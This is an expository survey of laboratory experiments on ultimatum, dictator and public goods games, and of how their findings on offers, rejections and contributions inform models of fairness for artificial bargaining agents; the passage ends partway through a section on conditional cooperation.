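# How experiments with human subjects inform models of fairness in artificial agents

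## Why models of fair agents begin with laboratory games

Research on fairness in artificial agents studies how software and robots can divide money, work or other scarce resources in ways that people accept. An agent is anything that acts on its own to meet its objectives, and a multi-agent system is a loose network of agents working on problems too big for any one of them. Such a system can include people as well as machines. Typical examples are programs that bid in online auctions, schedule air traffic or distribute goods in a large warehouse. Much of what designers know about the divisions people accept comes from behavioural economics, where volunteers play simple games for money.

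Designers need this knowledge because the usual way of building an agent leaves it out. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck explain in *Fairness in multi-agent systems* that designers typically assume perfectly rational agents that care only about their own reward. This assumption comes from classical game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It causes problems when an agent deals with a person. Suppose a program has €100 to share with a customer, and both get nothing if the customer refuses the offer. A customer who cares only about money should accept €1, so the program offers €1 and expects to keep €99. People usually refuse such low offers, and then the program earns nothing.

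In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, the abstract of his doctoral thesis, de Jong gives two reasons why selfish behaviour fails. One is that others reject it. The other is that in some tasks nobody earns much unless the agents cooperate, whether or not anyone objects to selfishness.

A designer can define a fair outcome formally, without human data, as researchers in computational social choice do. They pick a function that turns everyone's rewards into a single score, such as the average reward or the reward of the worst-off agent, and look for a procedure that maximises it. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, accept that this works if every agent is willing to follow the procedure and able to compute it, but they doubt that either condition holds in practice. Outsiders may enter the system, some intent on exploiting the rest, and the calculations can become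 intractable when there are many agents. There are also many scoring functions, and their axioms do not always make clear which one suits the task. Observed human behaviour gives the designer a basis for choosing, though it shows only which divisions people will tolerate.

### Experiments first, computation second

The behavioural research that de Jong and Tuyls draw on generally has two steps. Researchers first run controlled experiments on human subjects, and the choices they observe suggest a mechanism. For example, people may pay to reduce the earnings of someone who treated them unfairly, or refuse to deal with that person again. Both reactions require a sacrifice and bring no obvious reward, so researchers then need to explain why people react this way.

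In the second step, researchers build the proposed explanation into a computational model. Some simulate a population of players who learn or evolve, while others use evolutionary game theory, which tracks how successful strategies spread, or methods from statistical physics. If the strategies become fairer or more cooperative once the proposed mechanism is added, the researchers count this as support for the explanation.

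A simulation that ends in cooperation shows that a mechanism can produce cooperation under the simulation's assumptions, but it cannot show that the people in the laboratory acted because of that mechanism. According to de Jong and Tuyls, simulations of this kind have supported many different mechanisms, including reputation, the freedom to stay out of an interaction, and the freedom to change partners in a social network.

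Models of fairness are called descriptive or computational depending on their purpose. A descriptive model reproduces or explains what people do. A computational model, which de Jong and colleagues also call prescriptive, controls what an artificial agent does. A computer simulation is therefore still descriptive if researchers built it to explain human behavior.

A model that describes human behaviour well can work poorly as a controller for an artificial agent. Many descriptive simulations allow only two actions, cooperate or defect, and let players copy whichever neighbour is doing well, whereas a working agent often has a continuous range of actions and learns only from its own rewards. Bargaining poses another problem. If two learning programs together demand more than the sum available, both get zero, whether they missed agreement by a little or by a lot. A reward function that describes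 human bargainers well may therefore give the programs no information about which way to adjust their demands.

### Three games and the self-interest prediction

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, point out that a player who gives up income to benefit someone else can be rational, provided she acts consistently on her preferences. Predicting what players will do with money therefore requires further assumptions. The standard ones, which Fehr and Gächter (1999) set out in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, are that all individuals aim only to maximise their own material payoff and that all can reason backwards from the end of the game. Everyone must also know that this is true of everyone else. The self-interest prediction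 depends on all these assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one is wrong but not which.

The dictator game is the simplest of the three. One player, the dictator, receives a sum *e* and decides how much of it, *g*, to give to a second player, who must accept it. The dictator keeps *e* − *g*, so a self-interested dictator gives nothing. Since only the dictator makes a decision, the game involves no strategy.

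In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder *g* out of a sum *e*. If the responder accepts, the responder gets *g* and the proposer keeps *e* − *g*. If the responder rejects the offer, both get zero. A responder's strategy can usually be summarized by one number, the acceptance threshold, which is the smallest share he or she will accept.

Theorists find the prediction by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. Suppose the sum is 10 and offers are in whole units. A responder offered 1 or more accepts, because rejecting the offer leaves them with nothing. A responder offered 0 gets nothing either way, so accepting and rejecting are equally good. The proposer anticipates this and offers 0 if the responder would accept it, or 1 if not.

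Backward induction matters here because a weaker standard, the Nash equilibrium, rules out very little. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder's threshold is 5 and the proposer offers 5. The responder would reject a lower offer, a higher one would waste the proposer's money, and the responder gains nothing by lowering the threshold. So an even split is a Nash equilibrium as well. It fails under backward induction because a responder who wanted only money would accept an offer of 3.

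Human responders often do reject low offers. An even split is safe for the proposer but may be more than the responder requires. As de Jong and Tuyls note, if the responder would also have accepted 30 percent, then 30 percent was the better offer. The designer of a bargaining agent therefore needs to know the probability *p*(*g*) that a person accepts an offer *g* from a total of *e*, so that the agent can choose the *g* for which (*e* − *g*) × *p*(*g*) is largest. For example, if people accepted an offer of 1 out of 10 with probability 0.1 and an offer of 4 out of 10 with probability 0.95, the first would earn the proposer 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 on average and the second 6 × 0.95 = 5.7. Even an entirely selfish agent needs *p*(*g*), which can only come from data on people.

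A generous offer in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret because the proposer may want to be fair or may just expect the responder to reject a low offer. Researchers therefore compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer.

The public goods game has a group of *n* players. Each receives *y* tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whoever paid. The marginal return *a* is what each member gets back from one token in the pool: the multiplier divided by the size of the group. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, that player earns

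πᵢ = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back *a*, so a self-interested player contributes nothing if *a* is below 1. The group of *n* players gets back *na* in total, so it gains from every contribution if *a* is above 1/*n*. The dilemma therefore exists only when *a* is between 1/*n* and 1.

Fehr and Gächter put players in groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens, and set *a* = 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying the pool by 1.6. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows.

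| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Tokens in the pool | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

When all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. When nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If only one player holds back, that player keeps 20 and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the three contributors get only 24 each. Holding back earns a player 12 more than contributing when all three partners contribute (44 against 32) and when none of them do (20 against 8). The difference is always 12, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. If all four players follow it, they end up with 80 tokens in total, instead of the 128 they would have if everyone contributed.

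Repeating the game does not change the prediction if everyone knows which round is the last. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so self-interested players contribute nothing, whatever happened before. Their choices in round nine therefore cannot affect round ten, so they contribute nothing in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Both games have counterparts in the tasks designers give to agents. A service is in the proposer's position because customers it treats badly can leave. Agents that share bandwidth, memory or processor time are in a public goods game, since each can use what the others provide without contributing.

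People regularly depart from the self-interest prediction in all three games. Thielmann and colleagues give two possible explanations. Either the players are not acting on their own preferences, for instance because they are confused, or their preferences depend partly on what happens to others. Economists call these social preferences, which *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) defines by how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others.

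### What turns a game into an experiment

Researchers can attribute a departure from a theory's predictions to social preferences only after ruling out more mundane explanations. A subject may have answered carelessly, hoped for a favour in a later round, or wanted to look kind in front of a professor. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, traces most of the field's conventions to the aim of internal validity, which requires the laboratory situation to match the theory's assumptions. Otherwise, the data can't test its predictions.

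The convention economists hold to most firmly is paying subjects real money that depends on their choices in the way the theory assumes. A flat fee for turning up is not enough, because economic theory does not predict what people will claim they would do. Payment does not remove the wish to seem generous, but it means that a subject who wants to seem more generous than he is must give up money to do so. When subjects play many rounds, experimenters sometimes announce that they will pay for only one, drawn at random, so that subjects do not start taking bigger risks as their winnings grow.

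Economists also usually keep their instructions abstract. They ask subjects to allocate tokens between two accounts, without mentioning public goods or clean water, because subjects might respond to the associations instead of the payoffs. Fehr and Gächter called the pool a "project" and described punishment as assigning "points". Croson reports the economist George Loewenstein's objection that abstract instructions are also a context, just an unfamiliar one. Economists almost never deceive subjects in these experiments, because subjects who suspect a trick may stop believing that their choices determine their pay.

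Anonymity among subjects rules out gratitude or revenge after the session, and it can stop reputations from forming during it. Fehr and Gächter showed each player what the other three had contributed but shuffled the order on the screen every round, so that nobody could follow one person's record. The experimenter may still know who did what, however, and critics have argued that this gives subjects a selfish reason to appear considerate, which would lead experiments to overstate social preferences. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder tested this in *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory*. They changed subjects' anonymity from the experimenter in the same way in three common games and found no significant effect in any of them. This weakens the objection for those games, but it may still hold for others.

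Whether subjects meet again matters as much as whether they know each other. A theory of one-shot play is about people with no future together, and Croson points out that an experimenter cannot test it on partners who keep meeting. Subjects can still play more than once if their partners change. In Fehr and Gächter's "Stranger" treatment (a treatment is one version of the game, run for comparison with another), the experimenters reshuffled 24 people into new groups of four for each of ten rounds. Each player had 1,771 possible sets of three partners, so the same group was very unlikely to meet again in the next round. But the chance of meeting at least one of the previous three partners was about 36 percent, so the design relied on players not recognising each other. Fehr and Gächter also ran a "Perfect Stranger" treatment, in which nobody met the same person twice, and a "Partner" treatment,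 in which groups stayed together for all ten rounds. Changing partners removes the hope that being kind or punishing someone now will bring a benefit later, while repetition still gives subjects time to learn the game.

The people in one treatment may also differ from those in another. Random assignment makes generous people equally likely to end up in either, so with enough subjects a difference in behaviour is probably due to the rules. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) randomised the payoffs as well. They gave each subject a random rate of exchange between private money and the public good, and changed it after every decision, which let them measure how subjects respond as contributing becomes cheaper or more expensive. Fehr and Gächter had the same subjects play both with and without punishment, and reversed the order in some sessions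 to see whether experience of one version affected behaviour in the other. These methods don't make the volunteers typical of people in general. Most are students, though economists try to recruit from the whole university rather than from their own classes, where students may have learnt the prediction being tested.

The remaining choice is how to collect the decisions. In direct play, a responder sees one offer and answers it, so if she accepts half of the money, her decision does not show how she would respond to a fifth. Under the strategy method, she states in advance how she would respond to every possible offer, and the experimenter pays her according to her answer to the offer the proposer actually makes. This reveals her full acceptance threshold, which a designer needs to estimate *p*(*g*), and it prevents differences between responders from arising because they happened to receive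 different offers. *The better toolbox*, by Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari, counts the choice between the strategy method and direct play among the field's controversies. A responder who writes down that she would reject 2 out of 10 is deciding about an offer that nobody has yet made to her, and she may feel differently when she actually receives it.

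## Bargaining experiments: what people offer and what they reject

The ultimatum game began as an attempt to find the simplest bargaining problem worth studying. In September 1977 Werner Güth, a newly appointed economics professor in Cologne, received 1,000 German marks at a workshop to spend on experiments. Psychologists had already found that people often share a reward fairly when the recipient has no say. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Güth wondered whether people would still do so when the recipient could refuse. Subjects in earlier bargaining experiments usually talked face to face, so a deal could depend on charm or an old friendship. The ultimatum game allowed only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which made such influences much less likely.

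### The first experiment

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs of inexperienced subjects divide sums of DM 4 to DM 10. Falk reports in the lecture slides *Bargaining experiments* that every proposer offered more than DM 1. The average offer was 37 percent of the sum, and the most common was an even split, chosen by 7 of the 21 proposers.

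The subjects played again a week later, after time to think it over. The average offer fell a little, to 32 percent, but was still far above the self-interest prediction. Only two proposers offered half, and one offered DM 1 or less. Responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Elsewhere, Falk reports that responders in this study rejected 19 percent of 42 offers, or about eight. If those 42 offers cover both sessions, responders rejected about three in the first.

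Rejections are harder to explain by self-interest than even splits are. A selfish proposer may offer half because she expects the responder to refuse less, but a selfish responder has no such reason to refuse money from a stranger. A wish to help the group might explain why people pay into a public good, but it cannot explain a rejection, which leaves both players worse off. Güth and Kocher also doubt that rejections are mistakes. People may well be more careless when an error costs them little, which would explain why they reject small offers more often than large ones, but not why they so often reject substantial but unequal offers.

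The 1982 paper contains a second game, which Güth has said nobody reads about. The proposer sorted five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the responder chose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the proposer, but the responder earned 2 for a black chip and 1 for a white one. A self-interested proposer puts all the black chips in one pile and all the white chips in the other. The responder then takes the black pile and earns 10, while the proposer earns 18 from the white pile. The responder could instead take the white pile, earning 9 and reducing the proposer's earnings to 10.

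A responder who wanted revenge could therefore reduce the proposer's payoff by 8 by giving up only 1. Yet van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) report in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that the self-interest prediction did much better here than in the ultimatum game. They suggest that players had to do some arithmetic before they could see the unfairness. People also know "you cut, I choose" from everyday life and may accept whatever division it produces. If so, a model that considers only the final payoffs will miss part of what makes people refuse.

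### Whether experience changes the result

The economists Binmore, Shaked and Sutton replied in 1985 that game theory predicts bargaining well once people have some experience. In their version, two players had 100 pence to divide. If the responder refused the first offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and she made a counter-offer. She could expect to keep nearly all of that, so game theory predicts that a self-interested proposer will offer about 25 pence. In the first game, the most common offer was 50 pence, and responders rejected 15 percent of offers. When the responders became proposers in a second game, their most common offer was 25 pence.

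Falk gives several reasons to doubt this result. The instructions told subjects, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their own winnings. A split of 75 to 25 is also less offensive than 99 to 1, so people might have accepted it for reasons outside the theory. And since the proposers had just been responders, they may have felt entitled to a turn at the better role.

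Güth and Tietz tested the second of these doubts by varying how much the sum shrank after a refusal. The theory predicted a first offer of about 10 percent when the sum shrank to a tenth, and about 90 percent when it shrank to nine tenths. The actual offers averaged 24 and 30 percent, respectively. After subjects had switched roles and met new opponents, the averages rose to 33 and 41 percent. Experience moved offers towards an even split in both games, and so further from the prediction in the first.

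Ochs and Roth gave their subjects more practice by having them play ten rounds, each against a different opponent, with $30 to divide. Responders rejected 16 percent of first offers. In 81 percent of those cases, they then made a counter-offer that would have left them with less than they had just turned down. A responder who refuses $10 and then asks for $8 does not seem to be after money, but she may have misjudged how fast the sum would shrink. Güth and Kocher describe a study that recorded which figures subjects looked up on screen, and many made their first offers without checking how much would be left in later rounds. Such a mistake cannot explain rejections in the one-round game, because everyone can see that a refusal pays nothing.

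Van Damme and colleagues offer an explanation of the slow learning that doesn't assume players care about fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate and defecting always pays more, about half of inexperienced subjects defect. After ten games against new opponents, over 90 percent do. Ultimatum players hardly change over the same number of rounds. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but in the ultimatum game any split can be a Nash equilibrium, so players who arrive with a conventional split in mind have little reason to leave it. In one simulation with $40 to divide, a population that started at offers of about $33 stayed near there for some 6,000 rounds before it moved. Ten rounds in a laboratory are therefore too few to tell whether players have a lasting preference or a habit that would fade very slowly.

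### Generosity and the fear of rejection

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game, each with and without pay, to find out how much of an ultimatum offer is generosity and how much is fear of rejection. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the dictator sessions. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms, and each person played once with an anonymous partner. Each dictator had $5 to divide. The experimenters ran the sessions in April and again in September to see whether the results would repeat, and later ran a paid version with $10.

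When the experimenters paid their subjects, dictators gave significantly less than proposers offered. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers. It still explains something, because in the $10 dictator game 79 percent of dictators gave some money away and 20 percent gave half. The most common gift in that game was $3, though Falk reports zero as the most common dictator gift, without specifying the sum. Without pay, the difference between the two games disappeared and the ultimatum results did not repeat from one session to the next, which is a reason for caution about the unpaid questionnaires discussed in a later section.

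In 1995 Bolton and Zwick tested an impunity game, in which the responder could reject an uneven split but could not punish the proposer, because only she lost her money. The proposer chose between an even split of $4 and one that favoured him, such as $3.40 to $0.60. They compared this with an ordinary ultimatum game over the same choices, and with a version in which the experimenter could not see who did what. In the last five of ten rounds, the self-interested outcome (an uneven split that the responder accepts) occurred in 30 percent of ordinary ultimatum games, 46 percent of those hidden from the experimenter, and all of the impunity games. Fear of punishment thus accounted for far more of the even splits than any wish to impress the experimenter.

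Players in the impunity game were totally selfish, yet 79 percent of Forsythe's dictators gave something, even though neither group could lose money by being selfish. Bolton and colleagues ran new experiments to explain the difference and concluded that dictators decide how much to give out of everything they can earn in a session, rather than game by game. Forsythe's dictators played once, while the impunity players played ten times. A model fitted to single dictator games may therefore predict far too much generosity if a designer applies it to each of a hundred small transactions.

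The wording of the instructions matters too. Hoffman, McCabe and two co-authors ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could learn who gave what. Two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and fewer than 6 percent gave half. Hoffman's group took this as evidence that much apparent generosity is for show. But Bolton and colleagues tested secrecy directly and found no effect, and Barmettler and colleagues later found much the same. Bolton's group attributed the differences between studies to the written directions. Forsythe's subjects had read that the money was "provisionally allocated" to the pair, which makes it sound as if it belongs to both.

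Offers also depend on how the players get the money and their roles. In most experiments the sum is a windfall, so neither player has a better claim to it. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and the proposer's role sold for about twice the price of the responder's. Hardly anyone then offered half, and offers clustered around a third, in line with what each side had paid. Hoffman and colleagues got a similar effect by giving the proposer's role to those who did better in a quiz. The even split in the standard game thus depends partly on neither player having earned anything, though proposers who earned their role still offer far more than the minimum.

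### Larger sums of money

The first experiment involved only a few marks, so people might have rejected low offers because they had little to lose. Researchers have tested this by raising the stakes, sometimes in poorer countries where a research budget buys more. Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with sums of up to $100, when annual output per person was about $670. Slonim and Roth raised the sum in Slovakia from 60 to 1,500 crowns, and Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared $10 with $100 in the United States. Falk collects the offers from these experiments.

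| Experiment | Sum to divide | Offers observed | Offers below 20% | Offers of 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, McCabe and Smith | $10 | 24 | 0% | 83% |
| Hoffman, McCabe and Smith | $100 | 27 | 4% | 74% |
| Cameron | 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 0% | 66% |
| Cameron | 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 5% | 57% |
| Slonim and Roth | 60 crowns | 240 | 0.4% (below 25%) | 75% |
| Slonim and Roth | 1,500 crowns | 250 | 8% (below 25%) | 69% |

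Most proposers still offered close to half when the sum was five, ten or twenty-five times as large. The share who did so fell by only 6 to 9 percentage points in each experiment, a difference of a few people in the two smaller studies. Falk says Cameron's proposers moved closer to an even split as the stakes rose, but the proportions in his own table do not support this.

It is harder to establish how responders behave at high stakes. Some of Hoffman's subjects turned down as much as $30, and Cameron found no effect of the stakes on rejections. But responders received very few low offers at high stakes: one out of 27 in one sample and two out of 37 in another. Slonim and Roth had about twenty low offers at their higher stake because they observed each player over ten rounds. These experiments clearly show that people refuse sums that matter to them, but they are a poor basis for estimating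 how much the rejection rate for a 10 or 20 percent offer falls as the stakes rise.

### The offer that earns most

Of the 875 offers in the studies for which Falk has full figures, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and under 4 percent were below 20 percent. Güth and Kocher likewise put the average offer in the standard game at 40 to 50 percent. Responders almost always accept such offers. They accept less often as the offer falls, and the acceptance rate drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent.

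Because responders often reject low offers, a selfish proposer usually earns more by making a larger one. With 100 to divide, an offer of 40 earns the proposer about 60, since almost everyone accepts it. An offer of 20 leaves the proposer with 80 if it is accepted, so it would earn more on average only if responders accepted it more than three times in four, and they accept it much less often than that. Güth and Kocher conclude that the best offer is usually around 40 percent or an even split, which is about what people offer.

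The best-known evidence that proposers adjust to the responders they face comes from Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir, who in 1991 published the results of the same game played in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. To make the four versions comparable, they had the instructions translated and then translated back, matched the purchasing power of the prizes, and used an invented currency so that the round numbers would be the same in every city.

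In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was an even split. By the tenth round, proposers in the United States and Slovenia still most often offered half, or 500 units, but the most common offers were 400 and 450 in Japan and 400 in Israel. Israeli responders were also the most willing to accept any given offer up to 600, followed by Japanese responders. According to van Damme and colleagues, the most common offer in each country was the one that earned proposers the most, given how responders there behaved.

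This means a modeller can explain most offers without assuming that proposers care about fairness, provided that proposers have learnt what responders will accept. The responders' behaviour still needs another explanation. It also means that a bargaining program using an acceptance curve measured in Pittsburgh would have offered more than it had to in Jerusalem, and so earned less.

### Small-scale societies

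Students in four industrial countries are still quite alike. Henrich, an anthropologist, ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where the average offer was 26 percent and the most common only 15 percent. Responders rejected only one offer in 21. In interviews, the players said that both their role and the offer they received were a matter of luck, so they had nobody to blame for a low offer. Henrich and a large team then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies and reported the full results in 2005. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia.

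Critics pointed out that the field researchers had used different methods. Rejections were also so rare in many places that nobody could tell what proposers feared. Several of the team went back with a better design, and *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) analyses the results. The team again studied fifteen societies, though not the same fifteen, and drew subjects at random from the adult population. The sum was about a day's local wage, in ten coins or notes. The researchers used the strategy method, so they could observe responders' thresholds even where nobody made a low offer.

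The table gives averages for some of the societies as a percentage of the sum. The last column shows how often a deal would fail if every proposer in a society met every responder.

| Society | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable offer | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 26 | 27 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26 | 26 | 25 | 35 |
| Emory University students (US) | 32 | 41 | 21 | 12 |
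| Gusii (Kenya) | 33 | 40 | 38 | 15 |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 35 | 25 | 30 | 51 |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 40 | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 41 | 51 | 37 | 41 |
| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 47 | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| All fifteen societies | 37 | 39 | 18 | 14 |

Even within Kenya, the Samburu accepted almost any offer, while the Gusii refused most offers below two fifths of the stake. Maragoli proposers offered so little that their own responders would have rejected half of all deals. Offers match responders' thresholds only where people have had the chance to learn them. Roth's proposers had ten rounds to learn what responders would accept, whereas the Maragoli played once. The Maragoli also played at the end of a very long session, and the researcher there reported that some were angry by then.

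### Whether one motive explains the differences

Barr and colleagues ask whether all this variety could come from a single source: some people mind inequality more than others. They write this as a utility function, a formula for how much a player values an outcome. If the sum is 1 and the players receive *x*₁ and *x*₂, player *i* gets

*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (*k*/4)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²,

where *k* measures how strongly the player dislikes inequality. A player with *k* = 0 cares only about money. The gap between the two payoffs is squared because a penalty proportional to the gap would lead dictators to give either nothing or exactly half, and many give something in between.

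A dictator who gives *g* has utility 1 − *g* − (*k*/4)(1 − 2*g*)². This is largest at *g* = 1/2 − 1/(2*k*) if *k* is at least 1, and at *g* = 0 otherwise. A responder accepts *g* if *g* − (*k*/4)(1 − 2*g*)² is at least zero, since refusing gives both players nothing and a utility of zero. With *k* = 2, a player gives away 25 percent as a dictator and refuses offers below about 19 percent as a responder. With *k* = 4, the figures are 37.5 and 25 percent. When *k* is above 4, the responder also refuses very high offers, because she dislikes being far ahead too.

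The model thus uses one number to link a society's generosity to its rejections, and Barr and colleagues tested that link. It held well for offers, as proposers offered more in societies where dictators gave more, almost one for one. The model also correctly predicted that people would reject very generous offers mainly in societies where dictators gave a lot. A simple wish to punish greed would not explain those rejections.

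The model predicts that societies that give more will also demand more, but the researchers found no apparent relation between average dictator gifts and the lowest acceptable offers. The Samburu, for example, gave more than the Gusii but accepted much lower offers. Most societies accepted lower offers than the model predicts. The average dictator gift of 37 percent implies a lowest acceptable offer of about 25 percent, but the observed average was 18 percent. Formal tests contradicted the model in only three societies, but with around 30 people in each role, these averages are imprecise, so passing the test is only weak support for the model.

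The same weakness appears in a third game, where a bystander could pay 10 percent of the sum to fine the first player 30 percent for how he had treated the second. At these prices, the model predicts that first players will always offer enough to avoid a fine. But bystanders would have imposed fines on 30 percent of offers, again counting every possible pairing, even though nobody had treated them badly. Barr and colleagues suggest that players may not know how much others dislike inequality and so misjudge how little they can safely offer.

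They explain the low thresholds by proposing a further preference, for or against revenge, with the Gusii in favour and most other societies against. At the time they had independent evidence of such an attitude only for the Yasawa of Fiji. Until someone measures this preference separately, it is mostly a label for what the model doesn't explain. Some of the refusals seem to have had other causes. Four Sursurunga responders would accept only the whole sum, and said afterwards that they wanted all or nothing. They were known at home as difficult people who might answer a slight with sorcery, and they may have been trying to maintain that reputation.

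Despite these failures, Barr and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion is the main motive in all three games. Their evidence supports this better for what people offer than for what they reject. It also shows that proposers differ in how they respond to the threat of rejection. In all but one of the societies, the people who played as dictators also played as proposers, so the researchers could compare what each person offered in the two roles. Those who gave at least a fifth as dictators offered about the same when the other player could refuse. Those who had given nothing or a tenth, about 15 percent of the dictators, raised their offers by 23 points on average. The threat of rejection changes what selfish people offer and has little effect on the rest, a difference hidden by averaging over all proposers.

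### From the data to a model

For a given population and set of rules, a modeller can directly use the distribution of offers from these experiments, including the cluster at an even split and the minority who offer very little. A modeller can also use the rejection rate at each offer, which gives the acceptance probability *p*(*g*) that a bargaining agent needs. Both describe groups, and Güth and Kocher concede that after thirty years researchers still could not predict an individual's behaviour in the ultimatum game from their observable characteristics.

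The experiments do not show why responders reject low offers. A person who turns down 20 percent may dislike the inequality, want to punish the proposer, or be protecting a reputation, and the choice looks the same in each case. The reason makes no difference for an agent that only plays the ultimatum game with people like those in the data, but it matters once the rules change, because people who reject unequal splits in one game accept them in others.

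Falk describes two such games that Prasnikar and Roth ran. In one, nine proposers compete by making offers to a single responder, who can accept only the best. The average offer was $8.90 out of $10 from the start, and the winning proposer soon ended up with almost nothing. In the other, two players contribute in turn to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. The first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to pay for everything, which gives the first $3.70 and the second $0.42. Players converged on this outcome even when both knew all the payoffs. A rule such as "people reject anything below 20 percent" would mispredict both games. A model that works outside the ultimatum game has to represent what people object to. That may include how an unequal outcome came about, since responders are more willing to accept a 9 to 1 split when chance produced it.

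## Public goods experiments: contribution, decline and punishment

A responder in the ultimatum game can punish a proposer by rejecting a low offer, but players in the standard public goods game have no way to punish a specific person. A player whose partners keep their money can respond only by keeping her own in the next round, which also hurts any partner who contributed.

Contributions fall in a similar way in most of these experiments. Andreoni (1995) reports in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* that subjects who play ten rounds generally start by contributing about half of their tokens and end by contributing 15 to 25 percent. The self-interest prediction is therefore far off at the start and becomes more accurate towards the end.

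An earlier experiment by Andreoni counts against the idea that contributions decline because people gradually learn that contributing loses them money. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) recall in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that contributions recovered when he restarted the game after its last round. People who had simply learnt not to contribute would have had no reason to begin again. Reputation is not a sufficient explanation either, because contributions start high and decline in much the same way when experimenters reshuffle the groups every round.

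### Kindness or confusion

A purely self-interested player in this game would contribute nothing, so a player who misunderstands the incentives can err only by contributing too much, which looks like generosity. Andreoni designed his 1995 experiment to find out how much of this apparent generosity is error.

Andreoni recruited 120 economics students and put 40 in each of three conditions. They played ten rounds in groups of five, with new partners each time, 60 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. The first condition was the ordinary game. In the second, he paid subjects by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best strategy, but the payments added up to a fixed total, so contributors could no longer make the group richer, and a subject who contributed anyway had probably misunderstood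 the game. Subjects in the third condition saw their ranks but received the ordinary payments, because seeing one's rank might itself make people competitive.

| Condition | Tokens contributed, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Subjects contributing anything, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56% | 48% | 27% | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 46% | 23% | 9% | 90% | 65% | 35% |
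| Pay by rank | 33% | 9% | 5% | 65% | 20% | 7.5% |

Round five shows how Andreoni calculated the two shares. In the ordinary game, 75 percent of subjects contributed something. When he paid subjects by rank, 20 percent still contributed, which he attributed to confusion. When subjects saw their ranks but their pay didn't depend on them, 65 percent contributed, and he attributed the 45-point difference to kindness. The remaining 10 points could be kindness or confusion. In that round, kindness accounted for 60 percent of the contributors, confusion for 27 percent and the unclear cases for 13 percent. Over all ten rounds, kindness accounted for between 43 and 67 percent, depending on how one counts the unclear cases.

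Confusion accounted for 81 percent of contributors in the first round and 14 percent in the last. Kindness grew until the middle of the game and then declined. Andreoni suggests that subjects worked out the incentives, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when too few others joined them.

His method may overstate confusion. One subject who was paid by rank switched to contributing everything halfway through, explaining that he wanted to "give others a chance", and the method classifies him as confused. Payment by rank also makes the instructions harder to follow. The unclear cases come from showing subjects their ranks, which cut contributions over the whole game from 44 to 23 percent of tokens under the same payment rule. A designer who adds a leaderboard to a shared system might see a similar drop.

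### Sorting people by how they respond to others

If people give up because others contribute too little, their contributions must depend on what others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this directly with a version of the strategy method. Subjects played in groups of four, each with 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.4. Each subject first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

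So that both answers could affect earnings, a die selected one member of each group whose table would determine her contribution. The other three contributed the amounts they had chosen. Suppose those amounts were 4, 6 and 8, and the selected player's table had an entry of 5 for an average of 6. She then contributed 5, which brought the pool to 23, and earned 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. The subjects played only once, so nobody could use high entries in the table to encourage contributions in later rounds.

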